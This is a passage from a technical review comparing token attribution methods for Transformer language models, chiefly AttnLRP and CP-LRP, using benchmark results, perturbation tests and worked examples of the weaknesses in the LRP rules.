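| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Plain rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Last attention map × gradient | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
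| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and records the effect on the output.

Plain rollout did worse than random on both Llama tasks. On Wikipedia, replacing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than replacing those it ranked highest. This is likely because rollout favors early tokens in a model with a causal mask, while the next word often depends on recent ones.

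Weighting the attention maps by gradients raised the Wikipedia score from −3.49 to 9.79, well above CP-LRP. Gradient × input scored only 0.18 there, so neither attention weights nor gradients did well alone, but the combination came close to AttnLRP. The attention weights evidently contain a lot of usable information, which rollout loses by leaving out the value vectors and the chosen output. Covering every layer also matters, since weighting only the last attention map by its gradient gave 2.01.

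AttnLRP's remaining lead over gradient-weighted rollout is about a tenth of its score on Wikipedia and about a third on the reviews. Part of this lead may exist because gradient-weighted rollout sets negative evidence to zero.

On SQuAD, the two LRP variants differed most on Mixtral, where AttnLRP's top token was in the answer 96% of the time and CP-LRP's was 50% of the time. On Flan-T5, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Mixtral to its router and gated feed-forward layers, which they say Flan-T5 does not have. So most of the gap on Mixtral has little to do with attention, and it also depends on how they extended CP-LRP to such layers.

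On Flan-T5, gradient-weighted rollout's top-scoring token was in the answer as often as AttnLRP's, but its IoU was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for AttnLRP. It also gave small positive scores to much of the rest of the passage. On Mixtral, AtMan had the best IoU, 0.83, but its top-scoring token was in the answer less often than AttnLRP's.

The AttnLRP paper ran this comparison of its own method, though it did tune the settings of rollout, AtMan and one other competitor. Its results for image Transformers show why it matters which rule produces a gain. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule in the linear layers, while AttnLRP with the same γ-rule scored 6.19. The rule for attention therefore made little difference on images.

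### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, where the word that should matter is the verb's subject, which a parser had marked. They had each model choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 natural sentences, and used the methods to explain the difference between the two forms' logits. They kept only the cases where the model chose the correct form.

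Their benchmark improves on one by Ferrando and colleagues, who had marked the first subject in each sentence even if it belonged to another verb. Correcting this annotation error raised ALTI-Logit's score on the small GPT-2 model from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger change than many of the differences between methods that such benchmarks report.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average over all sentences. For each sentence, a method gets 1 if it ranks the subject first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. In the paper, "LRP" means CP-LRP.

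| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

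AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. On GPT-2 it came third, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP, both of which treat the attention weights as constants. On BERT, AttnLRP and the plain gradient norm performed about equally well.

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order of the methods changes between model families whose components are mostly alike. The benchmark doesn't show whether the methods or the models are responsible. If GPT-2 relies on other clues to the verb's number, such as "these" or "both", a faithful method will rank the subject lower on GPT-2, which will count as a failure on the benchmark. A perturbation test on the same sentences would help show whether the methods or the models cause the change.

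Gradient × input was hardly better than random on GPT-2. AttnLRP is the same calculation with a few slopes changed, and on the smaller Llama model those changes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.81. Part of the reason for ALTI-Logit's poor results on Llama may be the marker at the start of the text, which is usually the attention sink. In the heat maps that Arras and colleagues inspected, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and this marker, while AttnLRP gave high scores mainly to the subject.

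The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Arras and colleagues also tried counting a token as correct if its relevance was positive for the subject, or zero or negative for any other token. Gradient × input scored highest, barely above chance, and the methods that had found the subject most reliably scored below chance. They concluded that the measure rests on a bad assumption, because a method can reasonably give other tokens a little positive relevance.

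### Newer comparisons

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduced LTP, a method that carries the vector $u_w$ of the chosen output token backward through the network. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. Adjustable weights set how much passes back through the values, queries and keys of each attention head, and through the two branches of each gated feed-forward layer.

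Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP among their baselines, but they came very close to testing it, because LTP with its default weights should produce the same token scores. By default, LTP sends half of the relevance back through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys, and it splits relevance equally in the gated layers. AttnLRP's equal splits give the same fractions. LTP also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, treats the activation function's ratio $g(y)/y$ as its slope and holds the normalization divisor constant. With the default weights, LTP's published formulas therefore reduce to AttnLRP's.

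The test replaced embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. "Disruption" is the area under this probability curve when the top tokens are zeroed first, and "recovery" is the area when only the top tokens remain. The total is recovery minus disruption, which is again the area between two curves. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage and classifying film reviews.

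| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2 | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Raw attention did surprisingly well. The average attention from the last token came within three points of LTP on SQuAD and beat every gradient method on all three tasks. With Llama 2 on film reviews, it also beat LTP, by 31.85 to 26.32. This makes some sense for questions about a passage, because the model has to copy the answer from the passage and uses attention to find it.

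The setup also favored attention. Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the passage or the review, and on Known 1000 they left out special tokens. This would mostly exclude the first token of the prompt, where attention sinks usually sit. With Llama 3.1 on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, attention fell far behind.

Their experiments with the weights are directly relevant to the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Sending all relevance through the values and the ungated branch, which amounts to CP-LRP with constant gates, lowered the total on the Llama 3.1 reviews from 38.26 to 27.44. Changing only the attention part, so that nothing passed through the queries and keys, lowered it to 28.37. Relying entirely on the queries, keys and gates was much worse, at 6.54. The default setting scored higher in this experiment than in the table, so only comparisons within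 the experiment are safe. The attention-only change is better evidence than the Mixtral result for propagating relevance through attention weights, because it isolates the attention rule.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026) found a smaller difference, using 60 mistakes that language models had made on tests of instruction following, coding, mathematics and long agent tasks. For each method, the researchers masked the top-ranked tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred its wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. Masking the tokens ranked highest by either LRP variant eventually corrected every mistake, and the researchers consider the two variants about equally good for this purpose.

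In one case, the user asked for an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas, and the model wrote a comma. The gradient highlighted words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP and CP-LRP both highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". The model had evidently processed the instruction, since the instruction influenced its choice, but it did not comply.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares its own method, GIM, with five other gradient-based methods, including AttnLRP. GIM had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency for most combinations of model and dataset, but AttnLRP beat it for several. GIM corrects for cases where removing either of the two largest attention scores has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

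In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested AttnLRP on a benchmark for ranking attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of tokens. Their own method, which learns a ranking through many training steps, did significantly better than AttnLRP and every other method they tested, and took first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard. These results don't establish how the methods would compare on tokens.

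### What removal does to the input

In perturbation tests, as in leave-one-out, the output may fall because the damaged text is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Using the area between two curves reduces this problem, since both orders damage the same number of tokens at each step and some of the effect cancels. It can't cancel completely, because losing the verb and the negation may affect a model differently from losing articles.

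The choice of replacement can also change the result. For instance, deleting a token shifts all later tokens to new positions, whereas a mask or a zero vector leaves them in place. Liu and colleagues deleted tokens in their main test of Jacobian Scopes. Their best variant significantly beat the best competitor in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then repeated the test with padding tokens to keep the text length constant. Few of the other comparisons here report such a check.

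The choice of replacement can also favor one method over another. The first step of a perturbation test is a leave-one-out measurement. If leave-one-out uses the same replacement as the test, the token it ranks first necessarily causes the largest possible drop in that step. A method that measures something else, such as the effect of a small change in the embedding, starts at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

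*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by changing the model. Its Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by a mask symbol. A masked position is therefore a familiar input that means "no information here". This makes removing tokens a much fairer test for Steerling-8B than for ordinary language models like Llama, which never learn what a missing token means.

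### When a method keeps more text

Some newer tests avoid a strict order of removal. Soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) treats each token's score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token's embedding. The test sets the other embeddings to zero. Soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) does the reverse and removes each token with probability $s_i$. With $D$ for the distance between the original output distribution and the new one, and $D_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero,

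$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{kept}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{removed}}}{D_0}$$

These measures depend on the size of the scores, unlike the ordinary perturbation test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this makes comparisons unfair. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.26 words on average and the second keeps 2, so the output with the second will usually stay closer to the original.

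They found this on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than every established method in the test. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089, and Value Zeroing kept 8 and scored 0.032. The effect was less obvious for Soft-NC, where random scores removed far more words than the established methods but did about as well.

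Pramanik and colleagues used the uncontrolled measures to evaluate HETA and reported a Soft-NC of 10.3 for GPT-J 6B on one dataset, more than twice the score of the next-best method. Huang and Chan didn't test HETA, so it is unclear how much of this lead would remain if all methods removed the same amount of text.

Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

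$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. In the example, a target of 0.5 requires $\alpha = 0.5$ for the first method, which turns its scores into exactly those of the second. Both then get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

When the test controlled for the amount of text, random scores dropped to last place in sufficiency on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. No method was clearly best, since the best average was 0.505 on one model and 0.467 on the other, while last-layer attention scored 0.493 and 0.461. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

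Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. It is another method that corrects attention with gradients and values. For each chosen layer, it multiplies the gradient at the attention output by the value vectors and by a softened form of the attention weights, then sets negative results to zero.

Grad-ELLM's lead is fragile. On one model it averaged 0.520, and DeepLIFT, an older backpropagation method, averaged 0.517. On the other the averages were 0.919 and 0.887, but DeepLIFT would be slightly ahead without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ are above 2, while scores on every other dataset are below 1. Huang and Chan themselves note that Grad-ELLM suits soft measures better than tests that depend on the order of a few top tokens. They did not test AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

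They also separate two effects that most perturbation tests mix together, the loss of a word's content and the shift of attention to the remaining words. In the main version of their test, the model recomputes its attention weights after each removal, so the result includes both effects. In a second version, they freeze the attention weights at their original values and measure only the loss of content. CP-LRP also treats attention weights as fixed, so one would expect it to do relatively better in the frozen version and AttnLRP in the main one.

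## Weaknesses in the AttnLRP rules: products, softmax and position

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. When a model multiplies three quantities, the scores therefore depend on which two the program multiplies first. You et al. prove this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$, where $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$ and $x_3=4$, and the output and its relevance are both 24. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1x_2$, which it then splits into 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the program computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

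| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Single three-way split | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The equal split therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes.

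Even before anyone applied LRP to Transformers, its scores could depend on how a network implemented a function. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found two networks that computed the same function with differently arranged ReLUs but received different LRP scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, says that LRP is implementation-invariant only for the standard rules on particular families of architectures, and that custom rules can break this invariance.

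Achtibat and colleagues derived the equal split for any number of factors, so a program that recognized the whole product could give each input 8. This would fix the example, but scores could still depend on how a function is written. For instance, $x_1^2x_2$ equals 9 at (3, 1). If the program treats squaring as an activation function, the identity rule passes its relevance to $x_1$, and both inputs get 4.5. If it writes $x_1 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$ and splits three ways, $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 3. Integrated gradients also give 6 and 3, but the Shapley value gives 4.5 each. Both of these methods are implementation-invariant, so implementation invariance alone doesn't determine which scores are right.

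### Regrouping inside attention

You et al. also looked for the effect in a trained network. They used linear attention without softmax, where a head's output is a product of its queries, keys and values. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors for all positions, a program can compute the output as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. The equal split gives half the relevance to the values in the first version and to the queries in the second, with a quarter going to each of the other two.

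They trained a small handwritten-digit classifier to 85% accuracy and ran it both ways with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the 196 pixels had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two versions. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients gave identical scores for both. Despite this invariance, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP's correlations with it were close to zero (0.07 and −0.07).

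The regrouping problem is mostly theoretical for a single fixed model with ordinary attention. Softmax sits between the two multiplications, so no program can swap their order, and AttnLRP treats every head and token the same way. But software can run the linear-attention layers in models like Solar Open 2 either by building the table of query-key products or by accumulating key-value products in a fixed-size state. AttnLRP could then produce two different heat maps for the same model and prompt.

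If an explanation should describe how a network computes its output, different computations may deserve different explanations. This is a good argument when two models rely on different evidence, but it is much weaker when only the order of multiplication differs, because programmers choose that order for speed and memory, which have nothing to do with how much a word mattered.

Nothing in any Transformer requires values to get half of the relevance and queries and keys a quarter each, yet in "Who has the map?" these fractions help determine how "Bob" ranks against "map". The LTP experiments support sending some relevance through the queries and keys, but they do not show that these fractions are the right ones.

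### Two suspected errors in the softmax rule

You et al. suspect that the softmax rule causes further errors, including one they call structural bias. If all the attention logits are equal, softmax produces equal weights without any evidence from the input. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the tokens, although removing any one of them might change almost nothing. This criticism fits the older rule that divides the softmax remainder equally among the logits better than it fits AttnLRP, which leaves the remainder in a bias term and gives no relevance to a logit of zero.

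The other suspected error comes from the linear approximation. AttnLRP uses the slopes of the softmax at the actual logits, which describe small changes, but removing a token is a large change. For example, the two-token head from the explanation of AttnLRP had attention logits of 2 and 0, values of 1 and 3, and an output of 1.238. Masking the first token leaves only the value 3, so the output rises by 1.762, while masking the second leaves only the value 1, so the output falls by 0.238.

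| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out by masking | −1.762 | 0.238 |
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | 0.358 |
| AttnLRP | 0.335 | 0.179 |

Both LRP variants rank the first token higher, and leave-one-out ranks it lower. For a single head with output $o$, the effect of masking token $j$ is

$$\frac{a_j\,(v_j - o)}{1 - a_j}$$

Masking therefore measures how far a token's value lies above or below the head's weighted average. If the value equals the average, the score is zero, because the freed attention goes to the other tokens and the output stays the same. A full Transformer also has residual connections and many later layers, so this formula alone can't predict which LRP variant will agree better with leave-one-out.

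### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

To compare the variants, You and colleagues used two BERT models trained to classify sentiment, one on single sentences (SST) and one on whole film reviews (IMDB). They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also ran perturbation tests, and the "area" columns below give the area between the two perturbation curves.

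| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two were practically tied on IMDB. You et al. suggest the tie may be because words in longer texts are more correlated. In the perturbation tests, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP did slightly better on IMDB, so these tests don't favor either variant overall.

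On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens that supported the prediction most, while CP-LRP was better at finding those that mattered least. When the test removed the most relevant tokens first, the area under the curve was 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for CP-LRP, where lower is better. When it removed the least relevant tokens first, the areas were 0.88 and 1.00, where higher is better.

You and colleagues then applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to only some of BERT's 12 layers and kept AttnLRP's in the rest. These are some of the combinations:

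| Layers with constant attention weights | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

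They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and late layers. The SST correlations fit this well, since holding the weights constant in layers 7 to 12 produced all of the gain. But the highest IMDB correlation, 0.30, came from holding them constant in the first seven to nine layers, and doing so in only the last two layers made the agreement worse.

The SST areas change erratically depending on which layers have their attention weights held constant. Holding them constant in layers 2–12 gives an area of 0.98, and adding layer 1 lowers it to 0.79. Yet holding them constant in layer 1 alone raises AttnLRP's area from 0.83 to 0.87. Given changes this large, AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is weak evidence that it is the better method.

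These experiments also can't isolate the effect of the softmax rule. CP-LRP skips the softmax, but it also sends twice as much relevance into the value vectors as AttnLRP does. Neither method halves the relevance that follows a residual connection, so CP-LRP gives more weight to what attention brings in from other positions, relative to what was already there. This extra weight might explain the better agreement on SST. A version that keeps AttnLRP's half share for the values and discards the other half would separate the two effects, but You and colleagues did not test one.

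Their normalization could also affect the correlation, because they first scaled each set of scores to sum to one. This reverses the sign of every score and of the correlation if the original total is negative, and leaves the correlation unchanged if it is positive. CP-LRP's total stays close to the output logit, but AttnLRP's can differ from it much more because the softmax bias absorbs part of the relevance.

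Results from language models that read left to right are more favorable to AttnLRP. Achtibat et al. started from CP-LRP on Llama 2-7B and replaced only the attention rules with their own, which increased the area between the perturbation curves from 1.72 to 2.09 on film reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text. This gain was about half of AttnLRP's total advantage, and the rest came from the gated feed-forward layers. On Mixtral, the attention rules accounted for 20 of the 46 percentage points by which AttnLRP beat CP-LRP at finding the marked answer. You et al. acknowledge that their results cover only BERT and a small linear-attention network.

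### Whether leave-one-out is the right standard

You et al. treat leave-one-out as ground truth, which is questionable because leave-one-out misses redundant evidence. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring" and the model uses both words, an LRP variant that gives both high relevance may agree less with leave-one-out as a result.

Their own perturbation tests suggest that this matters. On SST, leave-one-out scored 0.78, slightly below both LRP variants, even though the first step of such a test is a leave-one-out measurement. On IMDB, it scored less than half as much as either variant. Part of the gap is probably because long reviews repeat their evidence. The test design also contributed, because You and colleagues scored single tokens but removed blocks of 16 tokens at a time to save computation.

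Masking a token can also produce inputs unlike those BERT saw in training, but leave-one-out still shows what the model would output without that token. For a fast estimate of the token's effect in short sentences with BERT, CP-LRP is the better choice. For whole reviews, a correlation of about 0.25 with leave-one-out is too weak for either variant to replace it.

### The zero point of attention logits

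Another weakness of AttnLRP's softmax rule is that adding the same number to all the attention logits changes their relevance but not the model's output. The output stays the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The relevance changes because the rule multiplies each logit by the bracket in its formula. In the two-token head, the brackets were about −0.105 for the first logit and 0.105 for the second.

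| Attention logits | Attention weights | Output | Relevance of the first logit | Relevance of the second logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 1.238 | −0.210 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 1.238 | −0.315 | 0.105 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 1.238 | −1.260 | 1.050 |

The brackets always add up to zero, so the total stays at −0.210 in every row. But the relevance of each logit can become arbitrarily large.

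This happens because the rule in effect compares each attention logit with zero, which has no special meaning for softmax. Masking a token instead sets its logit to minus infinity, and the two comparisons can give opposite signs. Suppose a token's value is above the head's output but its logit is negative. Attending to this token raises the output, so masking it would lower the output and give it a positive leave-one-out score. But AttnLRP gives its logit negative relevance, because raising the logit to zero would raise the output further. This disagreement in sign may contribute to AttnLRP's weak agreement with leave-one-out, though nobody has tested it.

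Whether a shift in the logits affects the token scores depends on where the shift comes from. BERT's keys include a learned bias that adds the same amount to every logit for a given query. This shift does not change the token scores at all, because the bias absorbs the extra relevance that reaches the keys and the changes for the query cancel out.

The shift can also come from a feature that the vectors at all positions share, and then the tokens receive the extra relevance. In the example, the first token scored 0.335 and the second 0.179. A shift of 1 from a shared feature changes these scores to 0.283 and 0.231. A shift of 2 changes them to 0.230 and 0.284, so the second token ranks first, although the attention weights, the values and the output don't change.

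LXT avoids a similar problem with output logits by explaining how far the chosen logit lies above the average. One could likewise subtract the average attention logit before applying the softmax rule. Each logit would then have a relevance of about −0.105 in all three rows of the table. But the choice of average would be another convention, since an average weighted by attention would instead give the two logits about −0.025 and −0.185.

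### Proposed repairs and later practice

You et al. propose treating a whole attention block as a single unit in the backward pass, but they do not specify the rule for it. Such a rule could make the result independent of the order of multiplication and the zero point of the logits inside the block. Researchers had solved a similar problem in image networks by merging each batch normalization layer with the layer before it, so that equivalent networks received the same scores.

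Two months later, Lee and Millan Arias took the opposite approach with DynamicLRP, which has separate rules for every basic operation. This creates more places where equivalent code can lead to different scores. Even addition is affected, because DynamicLRP divides relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Suppose $5 - 2 + 1 = 4$ has a relevance of 4. If the program adds 5 and −2 first, then 5, −2 and 1 receive about 2.14, 0.86 and 1. If it adds −2 and 1 first, they receive about 3.33, 0.44 and 0.22. The ε-rule gives them 5, −2 and 1 in either case.

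Researchers continue to use both ways of handling attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, another 2026 method, which holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. *HiLRP* uses CP-LRP's rule because that rule conserves relevance. Conservation favors CP-LRP over AttnLRP if you count the relevance in AttnLRP's softmax bias as lost.

The same paper shows that a sensible-looking heat map doesn't prove that the propagation worked. AttnLRP had no rules for some layers of the image Transformers it was tested on, so raw gradients had to be used there. The relevance either collapsed to zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heat maps still located the right objects, since scores that add up to zero still have a maximum.

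In some applications, the choice of attention rule makes little difference. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used faithfulness tests to choose rules for three biological models, and used AttnLRP's attention rule in two of them. Switching to the rule of Ali and colleagues in one model, STATE, produced nearly the same rankings, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two kinds of relevance. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the ten highest-scoring tokens held about 52% of the total attribution with AttnLRP and 51% with CP-LRP.

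### Relevance for position

The rules discussed so far assign relevance to a token's content but not to its position. Attention alone does not account for word order, so a Transformer needs a position encoding to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Llama uses rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The attention logit then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content.

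Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods lose relevance by ignoring positional encodings. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of a token embedding and its position. With rotary encoding, each layer applies its own rotation, so the pair has a separate position component for every layer. PA-LRP otherwise keeps the AttnLRP rules, including the equal split and the softmax rule.

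#### Learned encodings

A model with learned position encodings adds a position vector to each embedding, so PA-LRP uses the ε-rule to divide the sum's relevance between the two. If one entry of the embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the embedding gets 1.5 and the position gets 0.5. A method that reports only the embedding's share omits the 0.5, which violates conservation, as Bakish and colleagues prove in their first lemma. In three sizes of the image Transformer DeiT, the position share was 9% to 22% of the total relevance.

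One can avoid this loss without a new rule by stopping the backward pass at the sum and reporting its relevance as the token's score. PA-LRP's advantage for these models is that it can tell the two shares apart.

#### Rotary encodings

With $T_i$ for the rotation matrix at position $i$, the rotated query and key are $\tilde q_i = T_i q_i$ and $\tilde k_i = T_i k_i$. AttnLRP treats $T_i$ as a constant, like a weight matrix, and passes all the relevance back to the original query and key. PA-LRP treats the rotation as a second factor and applies the equal split, so in each layer the position receives

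$$R(T_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

Whether a fixed factor should receive relevance has no general answer. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns relevance even to a model's weights and biases, because it uses the scores to guide fine-tuning. But treating the rotation as a factor raises the grouping problem. A program can compute the same attention logit by rotating both the query and the key, or by rotating only the key by the difference between the two angles. If it rotates both, the query, the key and the two rotations each get a quarter of the logit's relevance, whereas the query gets half if only the key is rotated.

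A second lemma states that when positional encodings are applied inside attention, the combined relevance of embeddings and positions is conserved. The proof assumes that the underlying LRP rules conserve relevance, but AttnLRP's rules do so only if the total includes the relevance assigned to the softmax bias.

The third lemma is that existing rules are unfaithful when a prediction depends on position. The supporting example is an attention head with two input tokens and ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each attention logit according to distance. The query, key and value matrices are all zero, so the values consist only of a bias. The output depends on position alone, and existing rules give both tokens a score of zero. However, the example leaves out the softmax. With it, the weights would sum to one, and since the values are identical, the output would be the same at every position. Zero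 is also a reasonable score for a token's content when that content does not affect the output. It is wrong only if the score should also cover the token's position.

With ALiBi, relevance scores again depend on the arbitrary choice of where position numbering starts. PA-LRP splits a distance's relevance between the two position numbers in proportion to their size. For positions 5 and 3, the later position gets 5/2 of the distance's relevance. If numbering starts at 0 instead of 1, the same tokens are at positions 4 and 2, and the later position's share becomes 4/2.

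#### Adding only the positive parts

To get one score per token, PA-LRP adds up the relevance of the embedding's entries and of the position components in all layers, but it keeps only the positive numbers. With $e_{id}$ for entry $d$ of the embedding and $T^l_{ir}$ for entry $r$ of the rotation matrix in layer $l$,

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_d \max\bigl(0, R(e_{id})\bigr) + \sum_l \sum_r \max\bigl(0, R(T^l_{ir})\bigr)$$

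If two entries in a token's embedding have relevances of 3 and −2.5, the token gets 3 from them instead of 0.5. The final scores can't represent evidence against the output, and they no longer satisfy the conservation property that the lemmas were meant to ensure.

#### Results on language models

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on three Llama models trained to classify film reviews, and on Llama 3-8B without further training. The table shows the results of their "generation" test, which adds tokens to an empty text in order of relevance. The first number in each cell is the area under the activation curve (higher is better), and the second is the area under the squared-error curve (lower is better).

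| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position relevance only | Full PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, reviews | 0.779, 7.63 | 0.771, 6.79 | 0.796, 6.52 |
| Llama 2-7B quantized, reviews | 0.774, 11.35 | 0.758, 10.73 | 0.785, 10.14 |
| TinyLlama, reviews | 0.803, 8.07 | 0.788, 3.92 | 0.806, 4.92 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365, 66.40 | 0.374, 61.01 | 0.377, 61.29 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word | 0.559, 41.70 | 0.557, 40.54 | 0.562, 40.47 |

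Full PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in every row, but by at most 0.017 on the first measure. Error fell most on TinyLlama. The paper reports a 51% reduction there, but that figure matches the position-only version, and the full method reduced the error by 39%. In a second test, which removes the least relevant tokens first, full PA-LRP had a slightly higher error on TinyLlama than AttnLRP (4.08 versus 4.03).

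Position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues see as evidence that earlier methods had missed an important signal. But with rotary encoding, a position's relevance is half of the relevance that reached the query and key there, and this depends on the words as much as on their order. AttnLRP would carry the same relevance further back to all the tokens that shaped that query and key, while PA-LRP credits it to the position of the query or key. The good results may therefore reflect where attention was important more than they reflect word order.

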